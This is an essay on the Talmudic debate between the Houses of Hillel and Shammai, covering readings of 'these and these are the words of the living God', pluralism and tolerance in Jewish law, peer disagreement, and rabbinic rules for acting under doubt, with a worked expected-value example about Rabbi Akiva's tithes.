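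Abraham, in *Pluralism and Autonomy in Jewish Law* (2008), finds the proof puzzling. It shows that each school once rejected the other's practice, but Rav Yehezkel and Rav Yosef lived long afterward, when the law already followed Hillel. Abraham wonders what a ruling for Hillel could mean if people may still follow Shammai. He suggests that for Rav Yehezkel the ruling might bind only people with no view of their own, so a scholar convinced by Shammai's arguments could still act on them. That would explain the teaching, though Rav Yehezkel doesn't limit his permission to scholars.

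### Can both rulings be acceptable without both being true?

Rav Yehezkel's formula, or something close to it, appears in five places in the Babylonian Talmud. Hanina Ben-Menahem, a scholar of Jewish law, argued in 1987 that these passages show the rabbis didn't always assume there was one correct answer. One passage is about which shoe to put on first. Another is about a debt whose lender and borrower have both died. Rabbis disagree about whether the lender's children can collect the debt by swearing that, as far as they know, nobody has repaid it. Rav Hama says that a judge who rules either way has acted properly.

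In *Right Answers Revisited*, Hidary defends Ben-Menahem's interpretation. He distinguishes practical pluralism, which lets people follow either of two rules, from theoretical pluralism, the view that neither rule is uniquely correct. He accepts that the first doesn't entail the second, since people might allow both rules because they can't find out which is right. But he argues that the rabbis had other ways of dealing with ignorance. For example, when they didn't know who owned something, they could leave it with whoever had it.

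In many cases they could also have told people to play it safe. Hidary compares the case of someone who has lost track of which day is the Sabbath. Rava tells him to do only the work he needs to survive, every day of the week, because one of those days really is the Sabbath. Playing it safe with the Shema would be much easier, since anyone who lies down to recite it in the evening satisfies both schools. Rav Yehezkel still lets people choose, and Hidary infers that he considered both rulings authentic as well as valid.

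Hayes replies that the five passages show only practical pluralism. In three of them, the Talmud explains that both rulings are acceptable because nobody knows which authority takes precedence. Rabbi Hiyya, for example, accepts two opposing rules about a firstborn son's inheritance. According to the Talmud, he knew that the law follows Rabbi Judah the Patriarch, the editor of the Mishnah, against any one colleague, but he wasn't sure whether it follows him against several. If someone had settled that question, Rabbi Hiyya would have had a single ruling without learning anything new about inheritance.

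Hayes also finds the formula a little grudging. If you ask your business partner what color to paint the shop, the answer "you may paint it blue or yellow" sounds like approval of both. The rabbis' formula is more like "If you painted it blue or yellow, I wouldn't object," which might mean that your partner dislikes both.

Hayes points out that if everyone lies down for the Shema as a precaution, people will start to think that Shammai's ruling is the law. Rabbi Ishmael sat up at dinner to prevent this, in a story on the same page as Hidary's best example. This seems to me a good answer. The comparison with the Sabbath doesn't support Hidary's argument either, because a lost traveler who picks a day at random has no authority for his choice, while someone who follows either House relies on recognized teachers.

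Rav Yosef's two rulings also fit Hayes's account. Where two authorities disagreed about which shoe to put on first and nobody had decided between them, he allowed either order, but he wouldn't recognize a Shema recited Shammai's way. Hidary can explain this too, because he thinks the rabbis usually chose one binding law from several true possibilities. But if both theories predict the same behavior, we can't use that behavior to decide which is right.

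Hayes leaves the five cases open and doesn't conclude that the rabbis believed in one right answer. She accepts that some Talmudic sayings, including the declaration, express theoretical pluralism, though she notes that other scholars read them differently. But she worries that people's general statements may not match how they decide cases. For example, the Babylonian Talmud contains stories praising early rabbis for their wildly creative readings of scripture, but rabbis had almost stopped reading scripture that way by the time of the Babylonian Talmud. She also identifies rulings in which the rabbis thought there was a single right answer, which they named as the strict law, but preferred another for moral reasons or to avoid making enemies of their non-Jewish neighbors.

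### Keeping one community

*Untranslating Maḥloqet* (2025), an article about the Hebrew word for a rabbinic dispute, argues that this debate starts from the wrong question. (It counts Hayes among those who believe in a single correct answer, which doesn't match her own reply, but its main argument doesn't depend on this.) It proposes instead that preserving disputes served to hold a community together. Jewish groups in late antiquity had split over food, marriage and the calendar, and the sect that produced the Dead Sea Scrolls kept strictly apart from other Jews. In Yevamot 1:4, the two Houses disagree about similar matters but remain one community.

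This fits the marriage evidence better than either theory of truth does. Whether the Hillelites overlooked the problem cases or relied on warnings, families from both schools remained on good enough terms to arrange weddings. It explains the declaration less well, since people can keep the peace without calling their opponents' rulings the words of God. A wish for unity might explain why someone wanted to say this, but not what he meant by it.

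Early rabbis disagreed about whether to keep rejected opinions available. In the Mishnah (Eduyot 1:5–6), the majority says they are recorded so that a later court can rely on them. Rabbi Judah gives the opposite reason, that if someone claims to have received a contrary tradition, people can tell him whose rejected opinion he heard. The Tosefta has the same two explanations but switches who said which, so the rabbis' successors didn't agree about who had wanted to keep rejected opinions available.

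Maimonides, the twelfth-century philosopher and codifier, wanted to eliminate legal disputes. *Untranslating Maḥloqet* connects this with his view of human nature. People need one another to survive, because no one can produce everything he needs, but they differ so much that they can't live together without something to unify them. Law unifies them by making them behave alike, but unresolved disputes within the law bring back the differences it was supposed to overcome. Maimonides thought that the Mishnah was meant to end disputes and failed, partly because it often didn't state which side was right. In his own code, the *Mishneh Torah*, he stated the law without the competing opinions.

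So Maimonides shared the goal that the article attributes to the Mishnah's editors, but he thought that preserving disputes made that goal harder to reach. The case of Hannah's children gives his view some support, because in a community with one marriage law, nobody would have needed to warn the neighbors before a wedding.

### The saying in modern arguments

Modern writers have used these texts to discuss disagreements far from the rabbis' own. In his 1983 essay "Nomos and Narrative", the American legal scholar Robert Cover argued that communities such as the Amish create law through their shared stories and commitments, and that when a state's judges enforce one interpretation, they kill the others. Hidary cites the essay as a statement of theoretical pluralism. Cover drew on Joseph Karo, who had distinguished the values that bring a world into being from those that merely preserve it.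 In Cover's terms, the heavenly voice killed the House of Shammai's law as something to live by, although students continued to learn it.

Non-Orthodox Jews often cite the declaration in support of diversity among Jewish denominations. One objection is that the voice was speaking about two groups of qualified scholars who shared a legal system. Both Houses thought that Deuteronomy's marriage law bound them, and they argued about what one of its words meant. A Reform Jew who doesn't consider halakha binding has a more basic disagreement with an Orthodox rabbi, about whether the law binds them at all. The law committee of Conservative Judaism comes closer to the original case. In 2006 it approved conflicting opinions on same-sex relationships, all argued from halakhic sources, and left individual rabbis to choose among them. Members could vote for this practical pluralism while believing that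 only one of the opinions was correct.

The story of the marriages may be more useful between denominations than the declaration. Since 1983 the Reform movement in America has recognized some children of Jewish fathers and non-Jewish mothers as Jews, but Orthodox rabbis do not. An Orthodox family considering a match with such a person is in much the same position as the Hillelites were with Hannah's son. If the Talmud's editors are right about the warnings, then under this precedent the Reform family should be open about the facts and the Orthodox family should remain friendly while declining, though neither has to accept the other's view of who is a Jew.

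Keenan Davis applied the saying to bioethics in 2020. Rabbis disagree about whether a person is dead when their brain has permanently stopped working but their heart still beats. New Jersey law generally lets doctors declare death in such cases, unless doing so would violate the patient's religious beliefs. The state can accommodate both positions without holding that the patient is both alive and dead. Rashi's limit also matters if the disagreement is about a fact, because he didn't apply the saying to disputes about what someone had said.

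Others relate rabbinic thought to value pluralism, the view, usually associated with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, that there are several real values which can conflict and which no common scale can rank. Hayes discusses how rabbis read the prophet Zechariah's call for judgments of "truth and peace", given that a judge who declares one party right and the other wrong may not leave them at peace. Some concluded that Zechariah meant compromise. Others thought that compromise perverted justice, and still others wanted the judge to give a true verdict first and then help whoever it hurt. In all three views, truth and peace are separate goods. It doesn't follow that opposite verdicts are equally correct, so value pluralism fits the harmonist reading of the declaration better than the pluralist one.

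Abraham objects more generally to these modern uses. He thinks halakha supports tolerance, meaning a willingness to accept mistaken positions as legitimate, and that people confuse this with the belief that there are many truths. On his account, a qualified scholar should rule according to his own understanding because deciding for oneself has value, even if it leads to some errors. He quotes the Maharal, who preferred a judge who reasons from the Talmud and gets the law wrong to one who copies a ruling from a code without knowing the reason for it. The Maharal compared the second judge to a blind man walking along a road.

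Abraham's main evidence is that the authorities give this freedom only to qualified scholars. If every answer were equally true, he argues, there would be no reason to keep beginners from ruling for themselves. The restriction makes sense if beginners are more likely to be wrong, or to make bigger mistakes. But a moderate pluralist could reply that a question might have two good answers and a great many bad ones, and that telling them apart might take years of training.

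Tolerance describes what the Talmud's editors thought happened between the Houses. The Hillelites remained friends with families whose marriages they considered unlawful, but refused to marry their children. If we read the declaration itself as an expression of tolerance, though, we have the same difficulty as with the monist reading, because we must explain why anyone would call a mistake the word of God.

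## Humility, double tithing and deciding when unsure

The Talmud's editors say that the law follows the House of Hillel because its members were easygoing and put up with insults. It is not obvious why these qualities should settle legal questions such as how many lamps to light. In a passage that Abraham quotes, Joseph Karo asks whether the law would really have gone Hillel's way "merely because of their many good qualities" if their view had been wrong. He suggests that the editors meant to ask why the House of Hillel deserved to find the truth every time. If so, the law follows the House of Hillel because they were right, and their humility explains why they were.

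Karo doesn't explain how humility leads to truth, but he may have thought that God rewards humility with truth. Halberstam (2017), in *Epistemic Disagreement and ’Elu We’Elu*, considers the more ordinary possibility that people who study their opponents' case before their own examine the evidence more evenly, and so get more answers right.

The Talmud credits the House of Shammai with the better minds, which is a difficulty for Karo's explanation. In Yevamot 14a, translated in Sefaria's *Yevamot Mishnah 03*, the editors ask how the House of Shammai could have acted on its own rulings when the House of Hillel had the majority. One answer is that a majority counts only when the two sides are equally wise, and the House of Shammai was sharper. A defender of Karo can say that sharp people who don't listen make plenty of mistakes. But Karo also has to rewrite the editors' question about why the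 law follows the House of Hillel, because that question takes for granted that both schools' teachings are God's words.

A simpler reading is that the House of Hillel won the ruling as a reward for good character, as the editors suggest when they draw morals about humility from it. Halberstam mentions commentators who prefer the House of Hillel as followers of peace, like Aaron rather than Moses. Favouring such character makes some practical sense, because the losing side has to live with the ruling, and people accept defeat more easily from judges who can state the losing case fairly. Brilliance doesn't decide the law earlier on the same page either, where Rabbi Meir's colleagues don't adopt his rulings because they can't follow his reasoning. Abraham infers that judges should rule by what they themselves understand, even when someone cleverer is probably right.

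The Jerusalem Talmud (Sukkah 2:8) gives a reason missing from Eruvin 13b. According to the translation on dafyomi.co.il, Rabbi Yehuda bar Pazi says that the House of Hillel put the House of Shammai's words first, and sometimes saw their force and gave up their own view. Another rabbi objects that a later teacher might have chosen the word order, putting the House of Shammai first because they were older. Halberstam thinks this objection succeeds, but in the dafyomi.co.il translation the rabbis answer it. Nobody on the page challenges the claim that the House of Hillel changed their minds. A little earlier, a rabbi reports that the House of Shammai gave way to the House of Hillel in only one case, about a measure of impure produce that fell into a hundred measures of pure produce.

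This explanation connects humility with truth without assuming that the House of Hillel were cleverer. If they conceded whenever the House of Shammai persuaded them, then in the disputes that remained they had heard the other side's arguments and still disagreed. We can learn less from the House of Shammai's remaining disagreements, since they hardly ever conceded anything.

The same discussion ends with a ruling by Rav, a leading Babylonian rabbi of the early third century, that the law follows the House of Shammai in the case of the man whose table stood outside his festival booth. According to one report, his reason was that the House of Shammai had rebutted the House of Hillel's precedent and received no reply. The ruling is awkward because the Babylonian editors used this same dispute to illustrate the humility that won the House of Hillel its authority.

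### When equals disagree

If changing one's mind is a virtue, it matters what should prompt the change. Halberstam approaches this through a recent debate in epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge. Suppose you and I look out of the window, and you say it is raining but I say it isn't. We both have good eyesight and are sober. Philosophers call us *peers*, meaning that we have the same evidence and are equally able to judge it.

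The *conciliatory* view is that each of us should become less confident or give up our belief altogether, while the *steadfast* view is that each of us may stay as confident as before. If two equally reliable watches show 10:10 and 10:20, you would probably guess that it is 10:15, which makes conciliation seem sensible. Steadfasters reply that always conciliating would force us to suspend judgment on almost every controversial question. Some add that I know my own reasoning from the inside and may trust it more than yours. Conciliationists don't see why that should count, since you know your reasoning from the inside too.

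The rabbis of the Talmud look steadfast. They often yield in practice, for example to a majority, but they rarely give up an opinion just because a colleague of equal standing rejects it. The House of Hillel did change their minds, but they did so when the House of Shammai's arguments convinced them, which is consistent with being steadfast. A conciliationist would have become less confident on learning that the House of Shammai disagreed, before hearing any new argument.

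People often cite the declaration to justify the rabbis' steadfastness, reasoning that if both sides are speaking God's words, neither has any reason to back down. Halberstam argues that this fails because the standard explanations of the declaration all remove the disagreement the rabbis were supposed to be steadfast about. He compares the explanations to three baseball umpires.

The first umpire says, "I call them as they are." This fits Rashi's comment that a reason which fails in one case may hold in a slightly different one. Each case has a right answer, and the declaration means only that both sides reasoned respectably. The second umpire calls pitches as he sees them, like a pluralist who thinks each school has found its own truth. Both schools may keep their views, but only because the views are compatible. The third umpire says that pitches aren't anything until he calls them. On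 this account, a ruling works like a wedding officiant's pronouncement, which makes a couple married instead of reporting that they are. Before the ruling, neither school has said anything true or false, so they can't contradict each other.

Halberstam's argument works well against the second and third umpires, but he overstates it when he applies it to Rashi. If there is one right answer about the man with his table in the house, the two schools really disagree about it, and one of them is wrong. Still, Rashi's explanation gives neither school a reason to stay confident. Conciliationists think it should worry you to know that your opponent reasons as well as you do.

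Halberstam finds it even harder to justify choosing between two people who both know more than you. The later rabbis of the Talmud generally regarded the rabbis of the Mishnah as their superiors and didn't argue with them, but they regularly sided with one against another. A later rabbi who sides with Hillel because his argument seems better has to suppose that Shammai, who knew more than the later rabbi does, missed its force. A ruling by the heavenly voice doesn't raise this problem, since God knows more than both schools. Halberstam says he isn't sure what could justify the rabbis' practice.

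Abraham's idea of autonomy offers a partial answer. If it is valuable for judges to decide for themselves, they may have reason to rule by their own view even when they shouldn't be very confident in it. Abraham also points out that legal authorities could almost always avoid choosing between opinions by following the strictest one on every point. He takes the fact that they don't as evidence that they claim a right to decide. The Talmud's editors discuss a case where people did try to be strict on every point.

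### The wicked man and the fool

The Babylonian town of Nehardea had an L-shaped alley. Residents could carry things in an alley on the Sabbath only if they marked off its ends in the proper way. According to Hadran's *Eruvin 6*, Rav thought that an L-shaped alley counts as open at both ends, but that an alley open at both ends doesn't need a door. Shmuel thought that an alley open at both ends does need a door, but that an L-shaped one counts as closed at one end. Neither rabbi would have required a door in Nehardea, but the local authorities combined the strict half of each opinion and required doors.

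The editors object by quoting the teaching that anyone who follows the leniencies of both Houses is wicked, and anyone who follows the stringencies of both is a fool. They also suggest that this rule applies to any two authorities who disagree as the Houses did.

Rav Sheizvi defends the people of Nehardea by narrowing the rule. In the translation of Eruvin 7a on Sefaria, he says it applies only when the two stringencies contradict each other. His example is the disagreement over when a spine counts as incomplete. A human corpse's spine makes everything under the same roof impure, unless the spine is incomplete. The House of Hillel considered it incomplete if one vertebra was missing, and the House of Shammai only if two were. Shmuel said they disagreed in the same way about animals, which Jews may not eat if the spine is incomplete.

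Suppose that a corpse and a slaughtered animal are each missing one vertebra. The possible policies work out as follows.

| Policy | If the House of Hillel is right | If the House of Shammai is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both leniencies: eat the meat, treat the house as pure | Eats forbidden meat | Ignores real impurity |
| Both stringencies: refuse the meat, treat the house as impure | Takes needless care over purity | Gives up permitted meat |
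| Hillel throughout: refuse the meat, treat the house as pure | No mistake | Gives up permitted meat and ignores real impurity |
| Shammai throughout: eat the meat, treat the house as impure | Eats forbidden meat and takes needless care over purity | No mistake |

The table shows why the rabbis might have chosen such different insults. Someone who takes both leniencies is certain to break the law, whichever school is right. Someone who takes both stringencies never breaks it, though he always gives up something unnecessarily. He is even safer than someone who consistently follows one school, since that person breaks the law if that school is wrong.

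Rashi, as Newman (2013) reports in *Eruvin 2*, explains that the man is called a fool because he contradicts himself. He treats one missing vertebra as enough to make a spine incomplete in the animal but not in the corpse. This may seem unfair, since in the Tosefta's wording, translated on Hebrew Bible Study, he only wants to be strict with himself. But although he has avoided sin, he has no view about what the law is. The people of Nehardea don't contradict themselves, because they can consistently believe both that L-shaped alleys are open and that open alleys need doors.

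A person who is unsure could reply that he isn't contradicting himself either, because he doesn't believe both definitions of an incomplete spine. He doesn't know which is correct and wants to be safe. The next story on the page is about someone who seems to have reasoned this way.

### Rabbi Akiva's citron

Rabbi Akiva, a leading rabbi of the early second century, picked a citron on the first day of the winter month of Shevat and set aside two kinds of tithe from it. Farmers in the land of Israel tithed on a seven-year cycle. In most years they set aside a "second tithe", which the owner ate in Jerusalem. In the third and sixth years they gave a tithe to the poor instead. The seventh year had its own rules.

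Hadran's *Rosh Hashanah 14* explains the problem with the date. The House of Shammai began the new year for trees on the first of Shevat, and the House of Hillel on the fifteenth. If the third year of the tithing cycle was just beginning, the House of Shammai would count Rabbi Akiva's citron in the third year, so he owed a tithe to the poor. The House of Hillel would still count it in the second year, so he owed the "second tithe" instead. According to an early teaching, he gave both tithes, one following each school.

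This looks foolish under the rule, because one day can't belong to two different years. The editors answer that Rabbi Akiva wanted to follow only the House of Hillel, but he had forgotten whether they taught the first of Shevat or the fifteenth, so he covered both possibilities.

Rabbi Yosei bar Yehuda had already explained the story differently. He said that Rabbi Akiva was unsure about a separate dispute. Rabban Gamliel assigned a citron to the year when it is picked, as with a vegetable, while Rabbi Eliezer assigned it to the year when the fruit forms, as with other trees. Hidary (2010), in *Dispute for the Sake of Heaven*, regards both explanations as reinterpretations and connects them with discomfort at the idea that Rabbi Akiva, who lived after Yavneh, still worried about the House of Shammai's opinion. If Hidary is right, then in the original story Rabbi Akiva did follow both Houses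 to be safe, and later rabbis tried to explain this away.

The editors' answer changes what Rabbi Akiva was unsure about. The teaching itself suggests that he didn't know which school to follow. In the editors' version, he knew which school to follow but not what it had said. That is a question about the past with one right answer, like the disputes that Rashi excluded from the declaration. The editors clearly thought it was reasonable to play it safe when unsure about a question of this kind. Doing so also needn't have cost Rabbi Akiva much. In the version in Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Bikkurim.2.4*, he designated a second tithe, redeemed it with money, and gave the fruit to a poor person, so a single portion served as both tithes.

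### Rules for people in doubt

Halbertal (2020), in *The Birth of Doubt*, distinguishes doubt about reality from doubt about which rule applies to it. Doubt about reality arises when a wall collapses on the Sabbath and rescuers don't know whether anyone is under the rubble. The rabbis let them dig, because even a chance of saving a life overrides the Sabbath. Doubt about the rule arises when rabbis disagree about how late a person may say the evening Shema, so that someone can know exactly what time it is and still be unsure whether it is too late. The Mishnah and Tosefta are full of discussion of how to act in doubt, but Halbertal finds none in the surviving Jewish legal writings from outside the rabbinic movement in the same period or earlier, such as the Dead Sea Scrolls.

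The rabbis used some of the same methods for doubts about facts and doubts about law. If someone finds unlabeled meat in the street, it counts as kosher if most of the town's butchers are kosher. If judges disagree about the law, the majority decides. Gabbay and Koppel (2011), in *Uncertainty Rules in Talmudic Reasoning*, argue that these rules settle what to do without anyone estimating how likely anything is. The judges may agree on all the facts, so their vote can't be an estimate of the facts. And once someone has applied a rule, the decision stands even if it later leads to odd results.

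Milk is their clearest example. If kosher and non-kosher milk get mixed, the mixture is kosher only if there is more than sixty times as much kosher milk. Suppose 5 percent of cows have a hidden disease that makes their milk non-kosher. A dairy that pools the milk of a huge herd will almost certainly fall far short of sixty to one. Most commentators permit the milk anyway. Since most cows are healthy, each cow already counts as kosher under the law, so all the pooled milk counts as kosher too.

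Some rules were more final than others. In *Probabilistic Foundations of Rabbinic Methods for Resolving Uncertainty*, Koppel (2017) distinguishes rules that let people act as if there were no doubt, rules that settle a case but leave the doubt unresolved, and weak defaults that only break ties.

If "follow the House of Hillel" settles matters as firmly as the rule about cows, we can see why the editors wanted Rabbi Akiva to have forgotten what the House of Hillel taught. Had he remembered, he would have had no doubt to guard against, and giving another tithe in case the House of Shammai was right would have been as unnecessary as testing the pooled milk.

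### What the second tithe is worth

Philosophers who study *moral uncertainty*, which means being unsure which moral view is correct, often recommend keeping the doubt and weighing it. Halbertal mentions this literature as a neighbor of his own subject. One proposal is to choose the option with the highest *expected choiceworthiness*. For each moral view, multiply your credence in it (how confident you are that it is true, from 0 to 1) by the value that it gives the option, and then add up the results:

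expected choiceworthiness of an option = sum of (credence in each view × value of the option on that view)

Rabbi Akiva's citron can illustrate the method, though he made no such calculation, and Koppel warns that crediting the early rabbis with modern probability theory would be anachronistic. Suppose following Hillel alone is worth 10 if the House of Hillel is right and 0 if it isn't. Giving both tithes is worth 8 either way, because it always meets the obligation but requires giving a little extra. If Rabbi Akiva's credence in the House of Hillel is *p*, following Hillel alone has an expected value of 10*p*, so giving both tithes is better whenever *p* is below 0.8. At 0.7, for example, following Hillel alone has an expected value of 7, which is less than 8. At 0.9 its expected value is 9, so it is better than giving both.

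This calculation assumes that we can measure both schools' values on a common scale. The House of Hillel thinks the extra tithe wastes 2 points, and the House of Shammai thinks it gains 8, but we need some reason to believe that their points are the same size. If the House of Shammai's points were worth ten times as much, giving both tithes would be better unless Rabbi Akiva was more than about 98 percent sure that the House of Hillel was right.

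That problem is serious when people compare moral theories with little in common. It is milder for the two Houses, which shared a legal system that ranked offenses by seriousness. The Talmud's editors could therefore tell, in the dispute over the dead man's other wife, that the House of Hillel had more to fear from a mistake. Yohanan ben Nuri proposed a release ceremony for every such woman, a precaution like Rabbi Akiva's two tithes. But Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel asked what would then happen to the earlier wives in this position, whom the simple calculation leaves out.

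Nissim of Girona, a fourteenth-century Spanish rabbi, weighed risks in a similar way, though without numbers. Abraham explains that Nissim believed in a single halakhic truth and thought that violating it damages the soul. He told people to obey the sages even when they were mistaken, because the sages are usually right and disobeying them does more damage than following their occasional errors. His argument gives a monist a reason to follow the official ruling, but it doesn't rule out giving an extra tithe.

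On the pluralist reading, the extra tithe insures against nothing. The calculation gives following Hillel alone a value of 0 if the House of Hillel is wrong, but a pluralist thinks neither school is wrong. Following Hillel alone is then worth 10 for certain, and adding the other tithe only lowers the value to 8. A pluralist might still wonder which school's ruling is binding, but the heavenly voice answered that question.

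Suppose someone thinks the pluralist reading has an even chance of being correct, and that if only one school is right, it is the House of Hillel with a probability of 0.7. Following Hillel alone is now worth 10 in half of the cases and an average of 7 in the other half, which comes to 8.5. With these numbers, he can give only one tithe without being convinced that both schools were speaking God's words.
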